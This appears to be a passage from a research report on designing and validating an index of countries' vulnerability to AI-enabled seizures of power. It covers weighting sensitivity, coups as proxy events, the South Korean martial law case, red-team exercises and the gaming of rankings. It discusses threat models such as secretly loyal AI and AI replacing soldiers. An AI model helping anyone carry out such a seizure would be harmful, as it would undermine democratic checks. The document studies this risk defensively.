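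The Joint Research Centre (JRC) regularly audits other organisations' indices. In *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index*, Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues (2025) recalculated the ranks of 139 economies 5,000 times, varying the weights of the seven main groups of indicators, the method for filling gaps in the data and the aggregation rule. For 85 economies, the 90% range of ranks was less than 10 places wide. For seven, it was between 21 and 33 places wide, and Brunei, officially 88th, had the widest range. Nearly three quarters of the economies had an official rank fewer than three places from their median recalculated rank.

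(The audit's conclusion gives different figures. Its list of five unstable economies and its figure of 81% for small shifts match those in WIPO's *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2024 Global Innovation Index* (2024), so they appear to be left over from the previous year.)

The ranking in an index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizures would probably be more sensitive to the weights than the Global Innovation Index is. Countries that do well on one half of the innovation index usually do well on the other (the correlation is 0.90), so shifting weight between the halves changes little. AI centralisation, however, may well be negatively correlated with the other three components of the new index. The innovation index has one indicator like this, the share of young people in the population, which has a correlation of −0.76 with the total. Lagüera González and colleagues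 warn that such an indicator can make a ranking more sensitive to the weights, and suggest moving it out of the core index and publishing it as context. An index about AI needs to include AI centralisation, so the builder would have to keep it and accept a less stable ranking.

### Carrying errors in the ratings through to the ranks

All of this treats the data as exact, but expert ratings contain errors. The Rule of Law Index has a similar problem because it relies partly on opinion polls. In their JRC audit of that index, Kovacic and Caperna (2022) allowed for this by testing how the scores and ranks changed with the size of the poll samples.

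The builder can use V-Dem's published ranges to simulate error in its ratings. In each run, the computer uses each rating's range to draw a new value, with values near the best estimate more likely. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 68% range extends about one standard deviation either side of the best estimate, so a rating of 0.66 with a range of 0.57 to 0.75 has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The computer calculates the components from the drawn values, then applies that run's weights and rule. The builder adds rating error to the list of choices and calculates Sobol indices for it too.

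Suppose the errors in each of the three political components have a standard deviation of 6 points, and AI centralisation is exact. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of a country's total under an equally weighted arithmetic mean is:

√(6² + 6² + 6²) ÷ 4 = 2.6

Corvia's total is 60 and Belmar's is 55. The gap between them has a standard deviation of 2.6 × √2 = 3.7, so there is about a 9% chance that Belmar's true total is higher.

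But the errors may not be independent. If the same few experts rate a country's courts, army and ruling party, a harsh group could push all three scores up together. With perfectly correlated errors, the standard deviation of a total is 18 ÷ 4 = 4.5, and the chance that Belmar is really ahead rises to 22%. The builder should draw linked errors for ratings from the same experts, because drawing each one separately would make the ranking look more certain than it is.

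### Why a stable ranking can still be wrong

The test covers only the options the builder includes. Paruolo and colleagues point out that this kind of analysis requires the builder to model every source of uncertainty explicitly. If the builder had left out the three runs that used the arithmetic mean, Belmar would have come first in the other three, and the result would have looked completely robust.

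Replacing one option can have an equally large effect. Replacing the geometric mean in the six runs with the reversed version, which averages safety instead of vulnerability, gives:

| Weight of AI centralisation | Arden | Belmar | Corvia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 54.4 | 55.3 | 67.8 |
| 0.40 | 66.3 | 54.3 | 60.4 |
| 0.50 | 72.5 | 53.6 | 54.6 |

Across all six runs, including the three arithmetic ones, Arden now comes first in three, Corvia in two and Belmar in one. The countries and weights are the same as before.

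Testing a narrow range of weights can also make an index look robust. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), which scores how prepared countries are for the possibility of sentient AI, varied its two largest weights by five percentage points, and the new rankings had correlations above 0.99 with the original. If the builder of an index of power seizures tested only weights from 0.35 to 0.45 for AI centralisation, Belmar would come first or very nearly first under the arithmetic mean every time, even though experts could easily disagree about the weight by more than that.

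Leaving out countries with too little data also makes an index's rankings more stable. Before 2017, more than 40 economies in the Global Innovation Index had rank ranges over 20 places wide. Lagüera González and colleagues attribute the later drop in that number to a stricter rule on how much data an economy needs for inclusion. The rule makes sense for innovation, but if an index of vulnerability to power seizures dropped every secretive state, it would become more stable by excluding some of the countries that matter most.

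Even an honest test with a wide range of options shows only that the ranking is stable. If every indicator mostly reflected how rich a country was, changing the weights would hardly affect the ranking, but the index would be measuring wealth. In *Statistical Audit*, Saisana and Saltelli (2012) found that countries' ranks in the Rule of Law Index moved by fewer than three places in 90% of cases. The World Justice Project, which publishes the index, now cites the JRC's work in *Index Methodology 2025* (2025) as confirmation that the index is "a reliable tool". Lagüera González and colleagues are more careful, calling statistical soundness "necessary but not sufficient". Testing an index's validity, here meaning whether a plotter would find it easier to succeed in a country with a high score, requires evidence from outside the index.

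### When to publish bands

Saisana and Tarantola (2002), in *State-of-the-Art Report on Current Methodologies and Practices for Composite Indicator Development*, advise builders to show an index's values with confidence bounds. Readers tend to remember the rank and ignore the bounds, so builders should also publish individual ranks only where the evidence supports them.

When countries' rank ranges overlap, the builder should put them in the same band and list them alphabetically within it. A new band should start only where every country above the line has a range that ends before any range below it begins. Suppose four countries have these ranges:

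| Country | Range of ranks | Band |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 to 2 | A |
| Second | 1 to 3 | A |
| Third | 2 to 3 | A |
| Fourth | 4 | B |

In a full index, overlaps could join dozens of countries into one band, especially in the middle of the ranking. Ranks in the Technology Achievement Index varied most for countries in the middle, and *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* reports the same problem. The builder can add some detail by publishing how often each country ranks above every other country. In the original six runs, for example, Belmar ranks above Arden five times and above Corvia five times.

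The same caution applies to changes in a country's rank from one year to the next. If Belmar rises from 60th to 52nd but its range is 45 to 65 in both years, the builder shouldn't report that it has become more vulnerable.

Based on the original six runs, all three invented countries would share one band. If the builder can defend the product rule and varies only the share of key posts that people still hold, Corvia always ranks last, so it would be in a less vulnerable band than Arden and Belmar, which would share one.

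## Validating an index whose target event has never happened

There is no known case of an AI-enabled seizure of power, so a ranking of vulnerable countries can't be checked in the obvious way, by seeing where seizures happen. The lack of cases is weak evidence about how common such seizures are and almost no evidence about which countries are vulnerable.

### What zero events can show

Suppose the probability of a seizure is p in every country and every year, and no country-year affects any other. The chance of seeing no seizures in n country-years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

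(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 190 states over four years, n is 760:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/760) = 0.0039, or about 0.4% a year

At that rate, the world would expect about three seizures in four years and would still see none one time in twenty. The two states with frontier AI, the United States and China, provide only eight country-years:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/8) = 0.31, or about 31% a year

Few people would put the risk in either country that high, but four quiet years can't rule it out.

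The formula assumes that country-years are independent, which is doubtful when many governments buy AI from the same few companies. If a secret loyalty in that AI would lead to the seizure of either all 190 governments or none, the 760 country-years amount to only four observations, and the bound rises to 53%.

The assumption of constant risk is even weaker. AI could not replace an army in any of those four years, so they are poor evidence about a year when it can. If a seizure was technically impossible throughout, the 760 country-years provide no bound on the risk.

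A record with no seizures also cannot test the ranking. If the builder divides the 190 states into four equal groups by score, each group has 190 country-years, no seizures and the same upper bound of 1.6%. Belkin and Schofer's comparison of France with Syria shows a similar problem with ordinary coups, because coup-proofing in Syria hid the danger.

The builder therefore needs indirect tests. The pass marks below are proposals, and another builder could defend somewhat different ones.

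### Looking for missing pathways

An index can't be valid if it overlooks a common route to power. To check for this, the builder gives coup scholars, constitutional lawyers, military officers and AI security engineers the definition of an AI-enabled power seizure, but not the list of indicators. Each specialist writes down the routes somebody could take to carry one out. Two coders then check whether each route would change a country's score. The index passes if every route that at least two specialists named would change the score.

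Using two separate panels also gives an estimate of what both have missed. Suppose one panel lists 12 pathways and the other lists 10, with 8 on both lists. The second panel found two thirds of the first panel's pathways. If it also found two thirds of all the pathways that exist, the total is:

10 ÷ (8 ÷ 12) = 15

The two lists contain 14 different pathways, so there is probably about one that both panels missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate of missed pathways will be too low if the panels think alike, which is likely while so few detailed scenarios exist for them to read.

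### Comparing the index with other measures

The index should agree to some extent with existing democracy scores, because weak courts and legislatures matter to both. If they agree too closely, though, the new index is redundant. With a correlation of 0.95, they share 0.95² = 0.90, or 90%, of their variance. If the new scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the part that the democracy score doesn't predict has a standard deviation of:

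15 × √(1 − 0.90) = 4.7

In the earlier example, errors in expert ratings gave each total a standard deviation of 2.6 to 4.5 points, so most of what the index seemed to add could be error.

To test whether the index adds anything to democracy scores and income per person, the builder predicts each country's index score from those two measures. The builder then picks 20 pairs of countries with similar predicted scores but very different actual scores. Specialists who haven't seen the index say which country in each pair would be easier to take over. The index passes if they choose the higher-scoring country in at least 15 pairs, which would happen only about 2% of the time if they were guessing. The specialists may share the builder's mistakes, which would weaken the test, so nobody who helped set the weights should take part.

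A known-groups test checks whether an index separates countries already known to differ. Belkin and Schofer's index does this well for ordinary coups. Their data show no coups or attempts over 41 years in any of the five lowest-scoring countries, which were France, West Germany, the United Kingdom, Belgium and Italy. The five highest-scoring countries, which included Burundi and North Yemen, had 19 coups or attempts in a combined 109 years.

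The result is less impressive than it looks. A recent successful coup raises a country's score, so the test is partly circular. France's zero leaves out the generals' revolt in Algiers in April 1961. Almost any measure of wealth would also separate Belgium from Burundi.

A harder test would use ten pairs of countries with similar courts and incomes but different control over AI. For example, one country might let a single officer activate armed drones, while the other requires two people to agree. The builder chooses the pairs before calculating any scores, and the index passes if it ranks the countries correctly in at least nine pairs. But few countries publish such arrangements, and the index probably already uses the same facts as indicators. Passing this test is therefore weaker evidence of a good index than failing it is of a bad one.

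### Coups as proxy events

A proxy event is a past event that resembles the target event closely enough to test part of the index. Military and executive coups are the best candidates. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, keeps the largest record of them. Its 2026 update lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies since 1945, for a total of 1,161 events.

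Since vulnerability is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the test should compare successful attempts with failed ones:

472 ÷ (472 + 408) = 54%

Counting conspiracies as failed attempts would lower the success rate to 41%. Leaving them out is safer because, as Belkin and Schofer point out, governments sometimes invent plots as an excuse for repression.

The builder fits the weights of the three political components to attempts before 2005, then uses them to predict the outcomes of later attempts. One measure of accuracy is to take every possible pair of a successful and a failed attempt, and count how often the country with the successful one had the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. A reasonable pass mark is 65%, provided the index also does better than a simple model that uses only income, democracy and recent coups. Military and executive coups need separate tests, because they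 involve different components:

| Component | Military coups | Executive coups |
|---|---|---|
| AI centralisation | Can't test: close to zero in nearly every case | Can't test, for the same reason |
| Weakness of executive constraints | Weak test: courts seldom stop troops | Good test |
| Exposure of the security forces | Tests human chains of command but not shared software | Tests whether forces obey the leader |
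| Elite concentration | Tests whether it helps or hinders officers, which is still unclear | Good test |

Even a clear pass would validate the political components only for a world in which people hold the weapons. Those components may matter more or less once AI can replace soldiers. Company leaders are also almost absent from the record. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) finds that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians led only a small number.

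Plotters choose when to act. In a well-protected country, perhaps only someone in an unusually strong position will try, so attempts may succeed fairly often. In a poorly protected one, reckless plotters may try and fail. Success rates could therefore look similar in the two countries even if one is much more vulnerable.

Predicting which countries will have a coup in a given year is harder still. Belkin and Schofer's index, used alone, flagged 55% of the years with a coup or attempt, but 87% of its warnings were false. For a country's first coup since 1945, it flagged 47%, and 96% of its warnings were false. First coups are the closer comparison, because no state has experienced an AI-enabled seizure. Both tests also used the same years that Belkin and Schofer had used to build the index. The LSE students note that a higher threshold for warnings produces fewer false alarms but misses more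 real coups.

Classifying the proxy events is partly a matter of judgement. According to its version history, the Cline Center added 67 events on 10 February 2026, 47 of them after checking another dataset, and changed its coding of events in Mali, Serbia and Chad. A week later it removed a mistaken "conspiracy" label from one event. It had earlier reclassified a Brazilian case from December 2022 from an attempted coup to a conspiracy. It codes the January 2021 assault on the US Capitol as both a coup by dissidents and a self-coup, so the event could enter either test or both. The builder should state in advance which version of the dataset the test will use, and repeat the test with Powell and Thyne's data.

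### South Korea in December 2024

Process tracing reconstructs a case step by step, so unlike statistics on coups, it can show which safeguard stopped a particular attempt. President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law is a good case because it failed narrowly and the trials have produced a detailed record.

Preparations for martial law began about two months before Yoon declared it. On 4 December 2026, the Seoul High Court sentenced him to 23 years in prison for sending drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). The court also sentenced his former defence minister and the former head of military counterintelligence. The chain of command did nothing to stop the flights, which Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23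 years* (2026) dates to around October 2024.

The law required Yoon to hold a Cabinet meeting before declaring martial law. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* describes how he got around this. He told six ministers of his plan, summoned six more so that enough would be present, and began when four of those six had arrived. He never notified the other seven. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports testimony from several participants that he simply informed them of his decision.

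Some ministers then went along with him. An appeals court upheld the former justice minister's conviction for taking part and said he must have known that martial law was unconstitutional, according to ABC Color's *Un tribunal reduce la condena al exministro de Justicia surcoreano* (2026).

The National Assembly's vote stopped the attempt, but Yoon still had some forces on his side. In January 2025 he used the Presidential Security Service and police to keep out investigators who had come to his residence with a valid arrest warrant. The Security Service might have resisted rebellious generals, but it protected the president. This supports the rule that the index should count a force as a counterweight only against perpetrators who do not command it.

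To test the index on South Korea's martial law declaration of 3 December 2024, coders would score the country using only data from before that month, then compare each safeguard's rated strength with its performance that night. The index would pass if the safeguards it rated as strong held and it had an indicator for every safeguard that mattered.

It would fail the second part. Citizens' resistance helped give lawmakers time to vote, but none of the four components measures how likely such resistance is, and no indicator covers whether ministers can block the president. Belkin and Schofer included civil society in their index because unions and other groups can organise protests or refuse plotters' orders. In Bolivia in October 1979, for example, strikes sent a rebellious garrison back to its barracks. The builder should add indicators for civil society and for the Cabinet's power to block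 the president.

The case also shows where AI could remove an official's chance to refuse an order. Yoon ordered his staff to draft a statement for the foreign press that contained false claims. The appeals court ruled that officials don't have to follow unlawful instructions. An AI system could have written the statement without any official having to decide whether to obey.

A single failed attempt can't do much to distinguish between two indices. Suppose one implied that Yoon had a 20% chance of success and another that he had a 50% chance. The first gave failure a probability of 80% and the second 50%, so the evidence favours the first by:

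0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6

Ten independent failures with the same odds would favour it by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110 to 1. The builder should therefore trace many cases, including successful ones, and choose them before studying the details. Otherwise the builder could easily pick cases that suit the index.

### Exercises and short-term forecasts

Exercises can simulate seizures of power that use hypothetical AI. One team plans a seizure and another resists it, working from a file on a real country's laws, armed forces and AI contracts that omits the country's name and score. Umpires, who don't know the score either, decide whether each move works. Suppose plotters win in 7 of 10 high-scoring countries and 2 of 10 low-scoring ones. If the scores were unrelated to the outcomes, a gap at least that large in the expected direction would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the result would meet a 5% significance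 threshold.

Each country should have two exercises, one with today's AI and another with AI that can replace soldiers and officials. AI centralisation should matter much more in the second. If it makes no difference, either the component is wrong or the umpires don't believe AI would work as described in the threat model.

The main weakness of such an exercise is that the umpires have never seen an AI-enabled seizure, so it tests whether the index agrees with their view of how one would unfold. Players may also recognise the country from its file. The organisers should publish the results but keep the plans secret, since a convincing plan could help a real plotter.

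Forecasts provide evidence from the real world, though only about steps that might come before a seizure. Useful questions have clear answers within a year or two:

- If a court orders the government to stop using an AI system, will the government comply within 60 days?
- If the executive tries to replace officials with AI without the legislature's consent, will the legislature or a court stop it?
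- If auditors ask for the logs of an armed AI system, will they get them?

Each question is about whether a safeguard holds when someone tries to get past it, which matches the definition of vulnerability. A question about whether a president will buy armed drones would mostly measure the president's ambition. The questions also shouldn't repeat the index's indicators. If a country with one AI supplier still has one supplier a year later, that is little evidence that the index is valid.

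The Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and what happened, measures accuracy, and lower is better. Suppose there are 100 such cases and the safeguard fails in 10. A forecaster who says 10% every time scores:

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090

Another forecaster uses the index, giving 30% to the 20 cases in high-scoring countries and 5% to the other 80. The safeguard fails in 6 of the 20 and 4 of the 80:

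High-scoring: 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.210

Others: 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475

Overall: 0.2 × 0.210 + 0.8 × 0.0475 = 0.080

The index has reduced forecast error by about a tenth. To pass, it should also beat forecasts that use a democracy score and income. Passing would still be only partial evidence, because a government that ignores a court ruling on a welfare algorithm may never come close to a seizure of power.

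### The Global Health Security Index

The Global Health Security (GHS) Index, which scores how well 195 countries are prepared for epidemics, went through a real test soon after publication. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security developed it with the Economist Intelligence Unit. The first edition came out in October 2019, just as COVID-19 was starting to spread (Goldschmidt, 2022, *The Global Health Security Index*). The United States ranked first with 83.5 out of 100, and the United Kingdom second with 77.9.

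Goldschmidt lists six early analyses, from March to October 2020, in which countries rated better prepared did worse. Four reported correlations, ranging from 0.31 to 0.41. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* pointed out that Jamaica and Fiji had virtually eliminated the virus despite ranking among the least prepared, and that the index left out Taiwan and Hong Kong, two of the best performers by June 2020.

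Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared the index with COVID-19 deaths up to 1 July 2020. Once they allowed for other differences between countries, the index did not significantly predict deaths, but the share of people aged 65 and over did. Each extra percentage point was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. They also tested the Joint External Evaluation, a World Health Organization (WHO) assessment of preparedness. Its correlation with the index was 0.82, but it did not predict deaths either, so agreement between two indices is weak evidence that either is right.

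Later studies were kinder to the index, partly because the pandemic had spread. In Goldschmidt's sample of 20 European countries, the correlation between GHS scores and death rates changed direction:

| Date | Correlation |
|---|---|
| July 2020 | +0.52 |
| End of 2020 | None |
| July 2021 | −0.55 |
| End of 2021 | −0.71 |

Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary and Slovakia were among the five countries with the lowest death rates in July 2020 and among the five with the highest a year later.

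Better-prepared countries also tend to count deaths more fully and to have older populations. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* separates these effects, using deaths up to 300 days after each country's first reported case. A 10% higher GHS score was associated with a reported death rate about 3% higher. The death rate was 7% lower after correcting for incomplete data, and 10% lower after also adjusting for age. Only the last result was close to statistical significance.

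Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a similar conclusion for 183 countries. They used excess mortality, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, because it depends less on a country's ability to diagnose COVID-19. Its correlation with the GHS Index was +0.11. They then divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at American rates. The correlation became −0.39, so countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths for their age structure.

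This result warrants caution. It did not hold when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the WHO and *The Economist*, which rely more heavily on reported COVID-19 deaths. Their main analysis used the index's 2021 edition, published after the pandemic began. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* shows that the team included staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Madden (2026) found in *Covid-19 related excess mortality* that adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking of the countries he studied, though the adjustment probably matters more in a worldwide sample, where ages differ more.

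Even if the index did predict deaths, it may not have added much to more general measures. In Goldschmidt's sample, excess mortality had a correlation of −0.69 with the index and −0.71 with income per person. In Ledesma and colleagues' data, one of the best predictors was government effectiveness (−0.60), which isn't specific to pandemics. Practising emergency response plans wasn't significantly correlated with deaths (−0.12).

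In *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that across 59 countries, higher Global Health Security (GHS) Index scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When they looked at advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was no longer significant in most years. They suggest that such indices may be better at indicating a country's general capacity than at predicting deaths among similar countries.

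The 2020 studies tested the GHS Index too early and with poor data, but the later ones don't fully vindicate it. An index of AI-enabled power seizures could easily have the same problem. Its measures of courts and armies might predict which attempts succeed while its AI indicators add no predictive power, and a good overall result would hide this. There would also be far less evidence for testing it, because the pandemic produced outcomes for 183 countries and the first AI-enabled seizure may produce only one.

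### A test plan to publish in advance

Researchers studying the GHS Index could reach opposite conclusions by choosing a different date, measure of deaths or adjustment for age. Pre-registration limits this freedom. Before anyone sees the results, the builder publishes the predictions, data sources, calculations and pass marks, and hands the tests to a team with no stake in the index. The plan should include the consequences of failure:

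| Test | Result that counts against the index | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing pathways | At least two specialists name a pathway that doesn't change the score | Add an indicator or publish the gap |
| Added value | Correlation of 0.95 or more with a democracy score, or agreement on fewer than 15 of 20 pairs | Publish the AI indicators without a total |
| Known groups | Fewer than 9 of 10 pairs in the right order | Revise the AI indicators |
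| Past coups | Accuracy below 65%, or no better than the simple model | Revise the political components |
| Process tracing | Safeguards that it rated as strong fail in more than a third of cases, or a decisive safeguard has no indicator | Revise or add the indicators concerned |
| Exercises | Plotters' success isn't significantly more common in high-scoring countries | Stop describing the total as a measure of vulnerability to AI-enabled seizures |
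| Forecasts | No lower Brier score than forecasts from democracy and income | Stop using the total to choose which countries to help |

Even a good index will probably fail something. If it has a 10% chance of failing each test through bad luck, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one failure is:

1 − 0.9⁷ = 52%

The chance of two or more failures is only 15%. The builder should therefore apply the consequence in the table after one failure, but withdraw the overall ranking after two, until a revised version passes. The missing indicators for citizens and the Cabinet already count as one failure, so the builder should add them before registering the plan and then test the index on new cases.

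The plan also needs a rule for the first real seizure. In Belkin and Schofer's data, the lowest-scoring quarter of country-years had 2.1% of all coups and attempts, and the highest-scoring quarter had 61%. Suppose the new index is meant to separate countries equally well. If the scores were useless, each quarter would have a 25% chance of containing the first seizure. The evidence would then be:

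In the lowest quarter: 25 ÷ 2.1 = about 12 to 1 against the index

In the highest quarter: 61 ÷ 25 = about 2.4 to 1 in favour

One seizure of power in a country rated safe would count against the index far more than one in a country rated vulnerable would count in its favor. The exception is a country rated safe where plotters had already failed many times, because even a small chance of success on each attempt adds up. The team should therefore record failed attempts from the start.

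## Gaming and political pressure after publication

Governments will respond to the index long before a real seizure of power tests it. Some will fix the weaknesses it reveals, and others will try to improve their scores without fixing anything.

### How governments can bend a ranking

The cheapest way is a reform on paper. In the earlier example, Arden scored 1, 3 and 2 on the proposed AI items, which raised its score for weak executive constraints to 24. Suppose its legislature now requires government AI to refuse unlawful orders but doesn't provide for independent tests. The second item falls from 3 to 1, for a total of 4 points out of 9, and the component falls to:

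0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 44 = 18.5

No AI system in Arden has changed. Real indices have the same weakness. Babones notes in *Inside the V-Dem Rankings* that V-Dem bases two of the five parts of its Electoral Democracy Index on constitutions, and that Belarus gets a perfect score on one of them, "Elected Officials". Official documents can also lag behind practice. The World Bank's *How are governments using AI?* describes a survey of 60 economies, which found that officials often use AI informally before any formal guidance exists.

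A government can also supply selective or false data. Suppose Arden's main AI supplier, with 90% of the contracts, divides them equally among three subsidiaries. If the coders mistake these for separate companies, Arden's effective number of suppliers rises from 1.2 to:

1 ÷ (3 × 0.3² + 0.1²) = 3.6

Other governments will put pressure on the publisher, attack its legitimacy or promote a rival index. Each method suits some components better than others:

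| Method | Example | Most exposed component |
|---|---|---|
| Reform on paper | A strict emergency clause that the president ignores | Executive constraints, especially the items based on legal texts |
| Selective or false data | A secret control layer, or a television station in a cousin's name | Security forces, AI centralisation and media ownership |
| Pressure on the publisher | A threat to withdraw funding unless coders reconsider a rating | Any component with debatable items, especially executive constraints |
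| Attack on legitimacy | A claim that the ratings are only foreigners' opinions | Executive constraints and the signs of personalism |
| Rival index | A ranking that rewards AI strategies and new data centres | AI centralisation, because it has no established measure |

### What happened to Doing Business

The best-documented case of pressure on a publisher concerns the World Bank's Doing Business report, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The Bank hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to investigate how staff came to alter the data in two editions. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) sets out the firm's findings.

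In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about China's rank of 78th. The draft of the next edition ranked China 85th, because countries ranked near it had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to calculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled this out for political reasons. Staff also considered using only the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results, but applying the same rule to other countries would have raised them too.

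Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was advising Georgieva, then worked with the team's leaders to find data points that were open to reasonable question and that they could change. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about its effect, and no other country had the same law, so giving China more credit for it would not affect any other country. Three such changes raised China's score by nearly one point and moved it up seven places, back to 78th.

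The draft of the 2020 edition ranked Jordan as the most improved country and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov told staff to find a way to remove Jordan from first place. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, staff instead raised Saudi Arabia's score by adding a point for its treatment of debts and reducing the estimated time companies needed to comply with a new tax. Saudi Arabia was also paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the report scored.

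Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the private-sector contributors who supplied the data. An internal audit confirmed most of the country's reforms, but the team left out three of them on his orders. The omission lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points and removed the country from the list. He also brought forward a change in methodology after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score.

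Machen and colleagues do not accuse any government official of misconduct and found no proof that Kim directly ordered improper changes. Djankov denied any role in revising China's data. In a statement quoted in Niepelt's *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*, Georgieva disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her.

Many of the staff who made the changes knew they were wrong but feared for their jobs, especially those on short-term contracts. They also had no written rule to cite against some of Djankov's orders. The World Bank's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* points out that several other well-known indices used the report's data. The altered data could therefore spread to those indices. After somebody reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, the World Bank paused the next edition and began several reviews.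 It discontinued Doing Business in 2021.

An index of vulnerability to AI-enabled power seizures would contain many items as debatable as China's loan law. France's emergency clause, for example, had two defensible readings. If the builder publishes both readings from the start, nobody can later replace one with the other unnoticed.

### What B-READY changed

The Bank's replacement, Business Ready (B-READY), began in 2024 with 50 economies. It scores regulations, public services and how efficiently the system works in practice, and the World Bank's *B-READY 2024 report* groups economies by their results on each. The latest edition came out in December 2025 and draws on 58,000 firms and 5,000 experts, according to Rewmi's *Climat Des Affaires*. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* says this edition is interim and covers 101 economies, and that a fuller one is planned for 2026.

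B-READY, the World Bank's redesign of Doing Business, only partly closes the loophole that discredited the original, though Mint's opinion article *Ease of doing business* (2026) argues that it closes it. Asking firms about their experience reduces the reward for reforms that exist only on paper and the influence of any one analyst's reading of a law. But in 2017 the pressure came from the Bank's own leadership, and the Bank still publishes scores for the governments that own it. A survey of firms doesn't stop a senior manager from ordering a change to the results. Written rules might stop this, and the Bank now publishes a manual of B-READY's procedures and safeguards, but staff still have to feel safe using them.

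Publishing separate scores doesn't prevent people from ranking countries, either. Rewmi reports an overall score of 67.94 for Rwanda, the highest in Africa. That is simply the average of its three main scores:

(72.54 + 59.81 + 71.47) ÷ 3 = 67.94

A journalist could likewise take an equally weighted arithmetic mean of the four component scores in the new index, even if the builder had rejected that method.

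### India's dispute with Freedom House and V-Dem

In 2021 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, lowered India from "free" to "partly free". Tudor's *Why India's Democracy Is Dying* recounts that V-Dem reclassified India as an "electoral autocracy" the same year. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, replied that such organisations "invent their rules, their parameters", according to openDemocracy.

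*Global Perception Indices* (2023), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, objected that the ratings from Freedom House, V-Dem and the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) were almost entirely based on perceptions. It explained that India could not ignore the ratings because they feed into the World Bank's governance indicators, which the paper says make up about 18–20% of a country's sovereign credit rating. Article 14, an Indian news site, cites a report that the government asked the EIU about its methodology and sample size and received no answer.

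In early 2023 the Indian government began work on its own democracy index and gave the task to the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank that works closely with it on international policy. An official called the project an alternative to Western indices (openDemocracy, 2025). In April 2024, Kalia (2024) reported in *On global indices measuring democracy* that the government still intended to release the index.

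Despite all this, V-Dem still classified India as an electoral autocracy in its 2025 report and ranked it 100th of 179 countries on liberal democracy, according to The Wire (2025). The Indian government does publicise foreign rankings that favour it. In July 2026 it announced that India had risen from 82nd to 57th in a private foundation's ranking of pro-competitive reforms (IANS, *India rises from 82nd to 57th global rank in pro-competitive reforms*, 2026).

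India's government had a fair complaint if the EIU refused to explain its sample. But replacing expert judgement with facts from legal texts would make it easier for a government to score well with laws that exist only on paper, as Belarus's perfect score suggests. A government that commissions its own democracy index has an even clearer conflict of interest than the World Bank had. An index's builders would do better to publish the questions, the number of coders and how much the coders disagreed, so that critics can challenge particular ratings.

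### When rankings lead to reform

Rankings can also improve policy. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) examined whether the World Bank's Doing Business report led governments to make it easier to start a company. They tested whether four measures, covering up to 134 countries, improved faster after 2006, when the Bank first published a full ranking. They controlled for factors such as income, economic growth and World Bank loans.

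All four measures fell more after the ranking began. Once Doshi and colleagues allowed for the existing downward trend, the ranking was associated with about 2% fewer procedures and 5% lower costs, but both results were only weakly significant. The effects on waiting times and minimum capital were no longer distinguishable from zero. The Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which makes a clear break in 2006 hard to detect.

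They also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. Everyone saw the same economic facts about an unnamed country. One group also learned that it ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, the investors were 1.1 points more likely to recommend investing at 30th than at 130th. Compared with no rank, a rank of 130th lowered their answers by about one point. With controls for the investors' backgrounds, this gap shrank to 0.6 and was only weakly significant. A rank of 30th made no significant difference. If the same is true of vulnerability scores, countries with bad scores have the most to gain from reform, but also from gaming or discrediting the index.

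More than 50 governments set up committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Countries with committees rose about 1.03 places in the ranking for each reform, compared with 0.55 for the others. The committees may have chosen better reforms, or merely the ones that earned the most points. Doshi and colleagues take no position on the quality of the reforms, and they cite research that found large differences between the laws Doing Business scored and what firms experienced.

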